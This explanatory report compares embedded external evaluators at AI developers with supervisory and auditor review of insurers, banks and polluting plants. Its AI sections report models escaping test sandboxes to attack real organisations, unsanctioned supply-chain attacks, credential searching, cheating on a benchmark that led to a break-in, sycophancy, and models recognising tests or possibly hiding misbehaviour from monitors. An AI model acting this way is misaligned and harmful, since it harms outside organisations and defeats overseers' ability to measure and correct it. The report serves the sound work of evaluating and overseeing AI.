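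External evaluators have had their clearest successes when attacking a developer's defences from inside the company. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get round some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents within the company, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, then spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. In its list of work, METR says they discovered "a number of novel vulnerabilities". The companies' own staff had not found these weaknesses, and the companies could fix them without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was.

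### GPT-6 Astra in two simulations

OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI rated 34 of Astra's actions (about one per 1,600 tasks) at severity level three or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

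On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software that they trust and install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off.

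Both sets of figures can be right, because a model that rarely misbehaves overall may still do so often when it has the opportunity. OpenAI counted serious misconduct across many tasks, most of which probably gave the model little reason to attack anyone. The British institute built a situation in which an attack was possible and watched whether the model would carry it out. OpenAI's average is more useful to ordinary customers, while the institute's result is more useful to someone who wants to know how badly the model might behave when an opportunity arises.

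The institute's result shows that a model's average over many harmless tasks can improve while its behaviour in a narrow set of dangerous cases gets worse. It does not give the probability of such an attack by the model customers use, because that version has the filters. It is unclear what OpenAI changed in response.

### Tests that reached real organisations

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators have to give it tools and lower its safeguards. If they fail to isolate the test, the model can harm people outside it. This happened several times in 2026.

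OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded the boundaries of a test. It blamed the combination of test settings, controls and the models' growing abilities. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). The contractor Irregular ran tests in which models broke into real companies. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta was affected too.

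Government testers made similar mistakes. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during one of its evaluations. Some were directed at real people and organisations, though the institute knew of no actual harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify affected users. It also restricted internet access during tests and began reviewing its test designs and adding monitoring that can stop a model in real time, so that containment would no longer depend on the model staying within its limits.

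These failures also reduced outside testing. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The halt protected bystanders, but any model launched during it would have had no outside hacking test. Developers that cite the incidents as a reason to give evaluators less access would have a valid concern about containment, but a weaker case that outside evaluators are the problem. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark in an internal OpenAI test.

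Attackers can also target evaluators. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think secure connections and limited accounts can reduce the risk, but each additional organisation with deep access is another potential target.

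### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators assume that a model behaves in a test much as it will afterwards, an assumption that is getting weaker. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and Anthropic lists as a limitation in its August risk report that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 percent of the cases it takes for real work and in 1 percent of those it takes for tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the evaluator will measure about 2 percent. A second evaluator with equally recognisable tests will get the same result, so agreement between the developer and an outsider is weak evidence that the figure holds in real use. The outsider needs tests that look more like real work, or records of how the model behaved outside testing. The British institute tried a related approach with Claude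 Sonnet 4.5, removing features of its test environments to see which ones affected the results.

METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR said evaluators could not settle whether it had with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

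Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model achieved the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behaviour audit, and names METR and Frontier Design as external testers. But in its summary, METR did not attempt to assess whether Opus 5.5 had any particular alignment properties, that is, whether its aims and conduct matched what its developers intended. Naming METR as a tester therefore does not support Anthropic's claim about the audit scores.

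Even a model that behaves naturally is hard to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was difficult to learn much about other settings from evaluation results. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to systems of several agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew.

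### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Developers have responded to some of these problems by promising to let evaluators work inside their companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed evaluators. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the pledge was not legally binding.

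Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty was to lead the work. In October it announced a broader arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

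The embedded team is separate from the METR study published in November, which had begun earlier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

METR's terms are exceptional. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and only the top tier, which METR occupies, provides access like an employee's. Evaluators in the lowest tier will investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, starts in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

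Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice, while six people with an employee's access will struggle just to read what employees produce. His firm sells security services, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute, because six people can follow a few questions closely and will have to sample the rest. Bank examiners also work for the regulator, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

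OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Transluce has six weeks to assess how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

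thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than the one it agreed to.

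Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol in that OpenAI may not demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Awkwardly, though, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Employees may be cautious about talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs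 will volunteer less information, and embedded evaluators learn much of what is missing from the documents by talking to staff.

Apollo's four months will run until about March 2027. It plans to publish one report on whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and another on whether the company's tests and monitoring would detect it. It also plans to list the questions it could not assess.

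## How well does internal challenge correct optimistic assessments?

An insurer's risk staff work on an ORSA and its board approves it before a supervisor reads it, so any weakness the supervisor finds is one that internal challenge did not correct. Several supervisors have published their findings, which are the most direct evidence of how well that challenge works. But these findings are officials' judgements from reading documents, not controlled comparisons, so nobody knows how the same ORSAs would have looked without internal challenge. Supervisors who want insurers to improve also have a reason to dwell on faults.

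### Boards that leave little trace

In June 2015, half a year before Solvency II took effect, the PRA wrote to British insurers about the trial ORSAs it had reviewed. It considered them generally "of a reasonable quality", but some gave too little evidence of the board's involvement, particularly of its challenge. Most insurers had described their current and past risks reasonably well but their future risks much less well. Very few showed credibly that they had thought through how their risks could affect their strategy.

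EIOPA (2017) collected the experience of national supervisors up to the end of 2016, the first year under the new rules. Most insurers had an adequate process that involved the key functions. But board members seemed "not to be fully involved" and so did not challenge crucial parts of the ORSA, which affected the risk assessment and the stress tests. At most insurers, the board's strategic decisions did not reflect the ORSA's results, so the board had little reason to challenge them.

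BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, had similar complaints. According to its *ORSA Reports* (2017), insurers often failed to explain how senior managers had influenced the assessment, and mostly offered blanket statements that they had met the requirements. BaFin was also "very concerned" about old data. Many insurers carried out their ORSA in the autumn with figures from the previous year's accounts, so a board could approve a profit forecast in November without seeing that claims had worsened since January. Some insurers also offset risks that the standard formula overstated against risks that it understated, and concluded that the formula suited them. BaFin accepts such offsetting only under strict conditions.

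A missing record doesn't prove that there was no debate. The invented insurer's directors might have argued for an hour about the combined ratio of 94 percent and recorded only their approval in the minutes. But an insurer's own assurance that its board challenged the ORSA is also weak evidence. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) covers the answers of 93 small insurers that are outside the EU but follow similar rules. All of them said that their boards had steered the assessment and challenged the results. All also expected to meet their capital requirements throughout their forecasts, and none reported that its risks differed materially from the assumptions behind its SCR, although many had not examined the question.

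Just over half of the Manx insurers looked only one year ahead. A one-year projection at the invented insurer would not have shown the breach of the board's minimum in the second year.

Sweden has the most useful figures on internal review. The Swedish supervisor, Finansinspektionen, sent a questionnaire to 31 insurers and visited three of them for *Insurance Undertakings' Own Risk and Solvency Assessments* (2019). All 31 had a board-approved ORSA policy, and at 27 a key function, usually internal audit, had audited the ORSA process. Yet the supervisor found that many insurers had largely reused the standard formula, which describes a fictitious average European company, when they were supposed to assess their own risks. It also questioned whether all the boards were sufficiently involved and knew enough about those risks.

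So a basic fault was common even though nearly every insurer surveyed had an audit. The auditors may have checked only that each step took place, or they may have reported the fault to managers who did nothing. The survey can't show whether audits helped, because only four insurers had no audit.

Newer reviews have mostly looked at insurers' governance in general, but they suggest that the same weaknesses persist. Finland's supervisor studied internal audit at 22 insurers in 2024 and found shortcomings in the auditors' resources and competence and in the quality and scope of their plans, as well as room for improvement in how auditors and boards dealt with each other (FIN-FSA's *Governance under scrutiny in the insurance sector*). In February 2024, Malta's supervisor urged insurers to strengthen their boards' collective skills and to understand better how their business would cope with stress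 (MaltaCEOs' *MFSA calls on insurance firms to enhance Board of Directors*). In December 2025, more than ten years after the PRA's letter, the Irish supervisor was still telling life insurers that their minutes should show robust discussion and challenge, though its review concerned their ability to keep operating through disruptions (William Fry's *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance Newsletter for 2025*).

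### Stress tests that cause no stress

Supervisors have criticised stress tests even more consistently than they have criticised boards. The PRA wrote in 2015 that none of the reports it had reviewed contained sufficient evidence of appropriate stress and scenario testing. BaFin's *How insurers can get stress tests right* (2020) reported that, in spot checks of German ORSAs, numerous tests had no material effect on the figures they were supposed to stress. In many cases, insurers did not evaluate the results, or wrote only that their capacity to bear risk remained satisfactory. They usually changed one thing at a time, such as share prices or interest rates, and rarely combined a market fall with heavy claims.

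Some mild stress test results are justified, because an insurer with three times the capital it needs will pass most tests, and BaFin lets insurers with lower risks use simpler ones. Neither reason justifies a mild reverse stress test, in which the insurer starts from its own failure and works out what could cause it. The invented insurer has €100 million more than its SCR, so a reverse test of its ability to meet the SCR has to include a scenario that uses up that €100 million. But when the Central Bank of Ireland reviewed larger insurers' ORSAs, it found reverse stress tests that threatened neither the SCR nor the lower minimum capital requirement (*Insurance Newsletter*, 2021). Among the Manx insurers, 29 percent ran no reverse test.

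Many Irish insurers also placed "blanket reliance" on their parent companies to rescue them after a shock. Even a willing parent may be unable to help, because a shock that hits the subsidiary can hit the parent at the same time. The Central Bank of Ireland wanted insurers to test the assumption that their parent would rescue them instead of using it to make a bad result look better.

Insurers have made clear progress on climate change, where supervisors told them fairly precisely what they wanted. In 2021, when few ORSAs included climate scenarios, EIOPA issued an opinion on how supervisors should examine them. It later published optional guidance with worked examples for imaginary insurers. By 2025, most insurers in EIOPA's monitoring exercise included such scenarios, according to its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025). Because the change followed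 so closely on outside requests, it is hard to credit internal challenge with it.

But an insurer can include a scenario and still make it too mild. In a 2025 survey, Milliman found that European life insurers assumed an "extremely wide range" of economic effects in their sustainability stresses. Differences between the insurers' businesses can't explain much of this range, because they all operate in the same world economy. Some of them must be too optimistic or too pessimistic about it. In Gibraltar, which is outside the EU but uses a version of Solvency II, the Gibraltar Financial Services Commission asks for scenarios "on the edge of plausibility" in its *GFSC Guidance Note Solvency 2* (2025), including outcomes at least as severe as one expected once in 200 years.

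Insurers can correct such faults only if someone points them out, and supervisors haven't always done so. By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 national supervisors in EIOPA's review had given individual insurers feedback on their ORSAs and 20 had published general feedback. Eighteen had done both, and six had done neither.

### The Irish comparison of plans with results

None of these findings shows that insurers' central forecasts are too favourable. Testing that requires comparing old forecasts with what happened. The Central Bank of Ireland did this for a sample of insurers in 2021 and found that they tended to overestimate their future SCR and underestimate their future own funds, so their solvency ratios turned out better than they had projected.

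This is the best evidence against the suspicion that ORSAs are generally too optimistic. The result may be partly due to the opinion that Irish actuaries must give on each ORSA, although the supervisor did not test that. The newsletter doesn't give the number of insurers in the sample or the years covered. The comparison used only the insurers' base case, so it provides no evidence about extreme losses.

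The supervisor's explanation was that the insurers might have overestimated how much business they would sell and underestimated their profit margins. Assuming low margins is cautious, but assuming high sales is optimistic, even though it makes a solvency projection look worse because more business requires more capital.

The invented insurer plans to grow by 10 percent a year, which would give it a solvency ratio of 154 percent after three years. If it grows by only 5 percent a year and its combined ratio matches the forecast, it finishes at 172 percent. The supervisor's comparison would class the solvency forecast as prudent, although the sales plan was much too optimistic. If it grows by 5 percent and its combined ratio is 98 percent, it finishes at 144 percent. Both business forecasts were then too optimistic, but the errors partly cancelled out and the solvency ratio stayed above the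 board's minimum.

An insurer can separate these errors by comparing sales, margins and capital separately with its old plans. The Central Bank of Ireland found that few insurers considered how reliable their past projections had been, and it saw no evidence that they had compared expected with actual solvency ratios. If that is typical, most boards lack the simplest way to spot a forecaster who is wrong in the same direction every year.

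### What research on banks adds

Researchers have studied internal risk functions more rigorously at banks than at insurers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and well paid compared with the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

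Banks with higher scores in one year had lower tail risk in the next, measured by how far their shares fell on the worst trading days. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. This suggests that a powerful risk officer can restrain a bank. But a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the board's caution could explain these results. The study also measured how much risk the banks took, not whether they estimated it correctly, and a bank with poor forecasts can still be safe if it lends little.

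Two other studies looked directly at banks' risk estimates. Under international capital rules, large banks may use their own models to estimate borrowers' risk of default, and a lower estimate usually means a lower capital requirement. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the estimates of American banks that had lent to the same borrower through the same syndicated loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder for outsiders to dispute. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that they contained less real information.

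The comparison is strong because every bank in the syndicate assessed the same borrower. It shows that the banks' assessments varied with their need for capital, but it can't show which bank was right.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compares German bank loans under two regulatory systems at the same time. This was possible because banks moved their loans to the new model-based rules in stages. Banks that used their own models systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they gained more from it. In an earlier version of the study, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates.

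The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated to the regulator. The researchers took this as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk. If so, their lending staff were not being optimistic, and better training or a more imaginative risk committee would not have helped. These banks had risk functions, auditors and boards, and supervisors had to approve the models. Either the people in those roles missed the bias or they tolerated it.

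This evidence applies only partly to ORSAs, because an ORSA doesn't set capital and so doesn't give insurers the motive that these two studies identified. The closest equivalent in insurance is an approved internal model for the SCR. Insurers with such models accounted for about 38 percent of the Irish industry's total SCR at the end of 2020. The remaining motives in an ORSA, such as defending a dividend or a growth plan, are probably weaker than a direct saving of capital. The Irish comparison is consistent with this, since the sampled insurers erred on the side of caution. A bank's incentives are more like an AI developer's, since both gain directly from a low estimate of risk.

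Studies of insurers are more relevant but address slightly different questions. *Insurer Reserve Error and Executive Compensation* (2010), by David Eckles and Martin Halek, examines the sums that listed American insurers set aside for claims. Managers whose bonuses were probably not capped tended to set aside too little, which raises reported profit, while those who had probably reached their cap, or had no bonus, tended to set aside too much. The errors therefore depended partly on pay, which supports EIOPA's attempt to separate the pay of control staff from the results they check.

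Eckles, Robert Hoyt and Steve Miller found in a 2014 study that American insurers' share prices became less volatile after the companies adopted enterprise risk management, a company-wide approach often led by a chief risk officer. As in the study of bank holding companies, adoption may not be the cause, since better-run insurers may be more likely to adopt it. Neither study shows whether a strong chief risk officer or an in-house actuary makes an insurer's forecasts more accurate, which a board would need to know before relying on either.

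### When one man held both jobs

Equitable Life, a British mutual insurer founded in 1762, shows what can happen when the same person runs an insurer and checks whether it can keep its promises. Roy Ranson became its appointed actuary in 1982, a post with particular legal responsibility for monitoring whether a life insurer could meet its obligations. In 1991 he also became chief executive, and he held both positions until 1997.

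For decades, Equitable had sold pensions that guaranteed a minimum rate at which customers could convert their savings into an income for life. The guarantees cost little while interest rates were high. When rates fell in the 1990s and people lived longer, the guarantees became valuable, so Equitable paid smaller final bonuses to customers who used them. In July 2000 the House of Lords ruled that it could not do this. The ruling cost about £1.5 billion, and Equitable had set aside almost nothing for it. Equitable failed to find a buyer, closed to new customers that December and cut the value of its with-profits pension policies by 16 percent the following July.

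Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge whom the Treasury asked to investigate, concluded in his 2004 report that Equitable was mainly responsible for its own misfortunes. The guarantees were only part of the trouble. For much of the 1990s, the total policy values that Equitable showed its customers exceeded the assets behind them, because it had kept declaring generous bonuses and held back little for bad years. The non-executive directors lacked the skills to question this and depended on the actuaries for advice. They had to rely on the chief executive, whose policy it was, for expert advice on whether the bonuses were affordable.

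The regulators knew that Ranson held both posts, and in 2008 the Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised them for allowing it. The government later set aside £1.5 billion to compensate policyholders. The Treasury also commissioned a review of the actuarial profession, after which the Financial Reporting Council took over actuarial standards.

The Equitable case shows that a formally qualified expert offers little protection if he is judging his own strategy. But it is a single case, and famous because the company collapsed, so it can't show how often internal challenge fails. It also wasn't a fair test of the present rules, which require key functions to be operationally independent.

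Equitable's directors also had an excuse that the invented insurer's board would not have, because they would have needed to understand complicated guarantees and bonus rules, while the gap in the invented insurer's plan is easy to see. The harder an assessment is to understand, the more a board depends on whoever prepared it. That should worry the directors of AI companies, whose staff may be the only people with both access to a new model and the skill to test it.

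### Internal challenge at AI developers

Much of the case for internal audit at AI companies comes from governance researcher Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024, preprint 2023). He argued that auditors who report to the board rather than to executives could identify risk procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that auditors slow a company down, that executives can capture them, and that their value depends on their ability to recognise bad practices.

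His argument rests on the accepted role of internal audit in other industries, not on results at AI companies. The Swedish and Finnish reviews give some reason for caution. If auditors at long-established insurers lack resources and overlook common faults, newly appointed auditors at a fast-growing AI company are unlikely to do better unless they can get help from people who understand model testing.

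Two disclosures since Schuett's preprint show internal checks in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted several lapses. It had completed one set of tests three days late. In other tests, it might have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. So insiders can discover weak elicitation, the error an outside evaluator corrected in the hacking example. But Anthropic found it after the tests had served their purpose, and Anthropic itself judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

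In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its standard tests and a trial with users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery, so it went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called its decision to launch wrong. The testers had been right, but they had only an impression to set against favourable results, much like a risk manager whose doubts end up in an appendix.

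OpenAI, by contrast, shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. It did so after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The delay presumably cost OpenAI revenue and gave its competitors time. The company could have argued, as optimistic developers often can, that its safeguards would contain the problem.

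The decision therefore disproves the claim that a commercial developer will never let its own tests stop a launch. It also shows that the testers' bad news reached people who could act on it.

It can't show that the tests were the only reason. OpenAI had already dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face, and on 28 September, the day of the Wall Street Journal's report, the UK AI Security Institute published its results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. A company under that much scrutiny may heed a warning that it would have explained away a year earlier. OpenAI may have acted on the evidence from its internal tests because it feared another public failure.

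One stopped release is also weak evidence of how many dangerous models a developer's checks would miss. A developer whose staff catch only one unacceptable model in five still has about a 67 percent chance of stopping at least one if it develops five such models (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>), and it can then cite that decision as proof that its checks work. A developer that catches nine in ten could cite the same kind of evidence. Telling the two apart would require a list of all the releases that staff had questioned, with the managers' decisions and any problems that came to light later.

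## Does outside review correct optimism when the firm chooses and pays the reviewer?

An outside reviewer could keep the list of questioned releases that an AI developer might prefer not to keep, or compare an insurer's old forecasts with its results. But firms usually choose and pay their reviewers, and a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Insurers keep their ORSAs confidential, and no controlled comparison of paid and independent AI evaluators appears to exist, so the closest evidence comes from reviews of insurers' claims reserves, factory pollution and company debt.

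### Who checks an insurer's claims reserves

American property-casualty insurers, which cover risks such as car accidents and damaged homes, are easy to study because they must report how their estimates of old claims change. *In-House Provision of Corporate Services* (Weiss, Cheng and Lin, 2024) gives the example of Nationwide Mutual. At the end of 2006, Nationwide expected its claims for that year and earlier ones to cost $35.86 billion. Five years later it estimated the same claims at $35.69 billion, so its first estimate was about half a percent too high. If an insurer's estimate later rises, it had set aside too little and looked richer than it was.

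Insurers in financial trouble have the most to gain from underestimating claims. *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* (Petroni, 1992) found that managers of weak insurers underestimated their claims relative to other insurers, even after allowing for economic conditions outside their control.

Outside reviewers might stop insurers from setting their reserves too low. Petroni and Beasley (1996), in *Errors in accounting estimates and their relation to audit firm type*, studied whether errors in claims reserves vary with the kind of audit firm. Gaver and Paterson (2001), in *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management*, extended that work to include the actuary who evaluates the reserves. They compared the reserves that 465 insurers set in 1993 under different pairs of auditor and actuary. When both came from the "Big Six", the largest accounting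 firms of the time, under-reserving by financially weak insurers almost disappeared. Actuaries from outside the Big Six made less difference.

A Big Six auditor therefore seems to have done worse work for struggling insurers when it relied on another firm's actuary for the reserves, which are a property-casualty insurer's largest liability. Gaver and Paterson conjecture that actuaries inside accounting firms think more about what happens to the auditor if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

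Insurers choose their auditors, which could explain part of the result. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* describes why managers might look for a lenient one. An American auditor that doubts a company can stay in business must say so in its opinion, and the share price and the executives tend to suffer. A weak insurer that planned to understate its claims might have avoided the Big Six, or they might have turned it away. The insurers they did review would then have been more honest to begin with. The result also comes from a single year's reserves, in a period when the industry as a whole was setting aside too much. The same auditors might have had less success around 2000, when the industry was setting aside too little.

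Weiss and colleagues asked whether an outside actuary is stricter than an employee. American property-casualty insurers have needed an actuary to certify their reserves since 1980. Regulators considered requiring that the actuary be independent but decided against it. Using 7,455 yearly observations from 1999 to 2010, the researchers found more under-reserving at insurers that employed the certifying actuary than at those that used an outside one. They found this among both healthy and weak insurers, and the under-reserving was greater at the weak ones.

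Managers who want flattering accounts may prefer an in-house actuary, so the researchers also compared 1,411 observations of insurers with in-house actuaries to similar observations of insurers with external ones. They could match insurers on size and type of business but not on their managers' honesty. An earlier study of Canadian insurers by Kelly, Kleffner and Li (2012) found no significant link between in-house actuaries and the size of reserve errors, though it did not distinguish estimates that were too low from ones that were too high.

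The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting by listed American companies. Afterwards, weak listed insurers with external actuaries became more cautious, but those with in-house actuaries showed no significant change. Weiss and colleagues had expected external actuaries to respond because the law increased their legal liability and the risk to their reputation.

The insurers in these studies also hired the external actuaries, so a review can be useful even when the client pays for it. If the hypothetical insurer is deciding whether an employee or a consultant should question its combined ratio of 94 percent, this evidence slightly favours the consultant. But both studies concern estimates of money the insurer already owes, which can be checked against later payments. A consultant who accepts an optimistic three-year plan is harder to prove wrong, because she can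 blame the market if results fall short.

Insurers can't choose the state regulators who examine their finances. *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022), from Syracuse University's Whitman School, summarises a study in which property-casualty insurers reported more cautious reserves after these examinations. The researchers looked at the year of the examination and the following two. One of them, Willie Reddic, a former state insurance regulator, points out that a regulator can close an insurer down while an accounting firm cannot. Fear of that power may explain the caution just as well as the examiners' independence does. More cautious reserves are also not always more accurate, since an insurer that already had enough may have added a margin to satisfy the examiners.

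### An experiment with pollution auditors

Unlike the researchers discussed above, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) could decide who reviewed whom. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports their experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996.

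Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and send its report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

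Few people trusted the reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. The researchers thought a proper audit would cost much more than that at most plants, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and only skimmed them.

The researchers studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

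Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
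| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Even under the new system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it).

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. A lack of skill also cannot explain most of the false reports, because the same firms did better work at the assigned plants.

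Plants in the new system also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell, but air pollution showed no clear change.

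Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities more than 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

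### Why no single change gets the credit

The plants in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. If the regulator assigned auditors but set the fee too low, they could not afford to do the work.

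The researchers did find hints about two of the changes. When the accuracy bonus began, pollution readings in the new system's audit reports rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to their earlier trend. At plants under the old system, auditors were more accurate if a college had recently re-checked one of their other clients. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly decide who faced the bonus or a recent re-check. A government that only took over the choice of auditor could not count on the same improvement.

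Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the new system's gross costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits from lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that two years may have been too short for the re-checkers to start colluding with the auditors.

### When the borrower pays for its rating

Companies often pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

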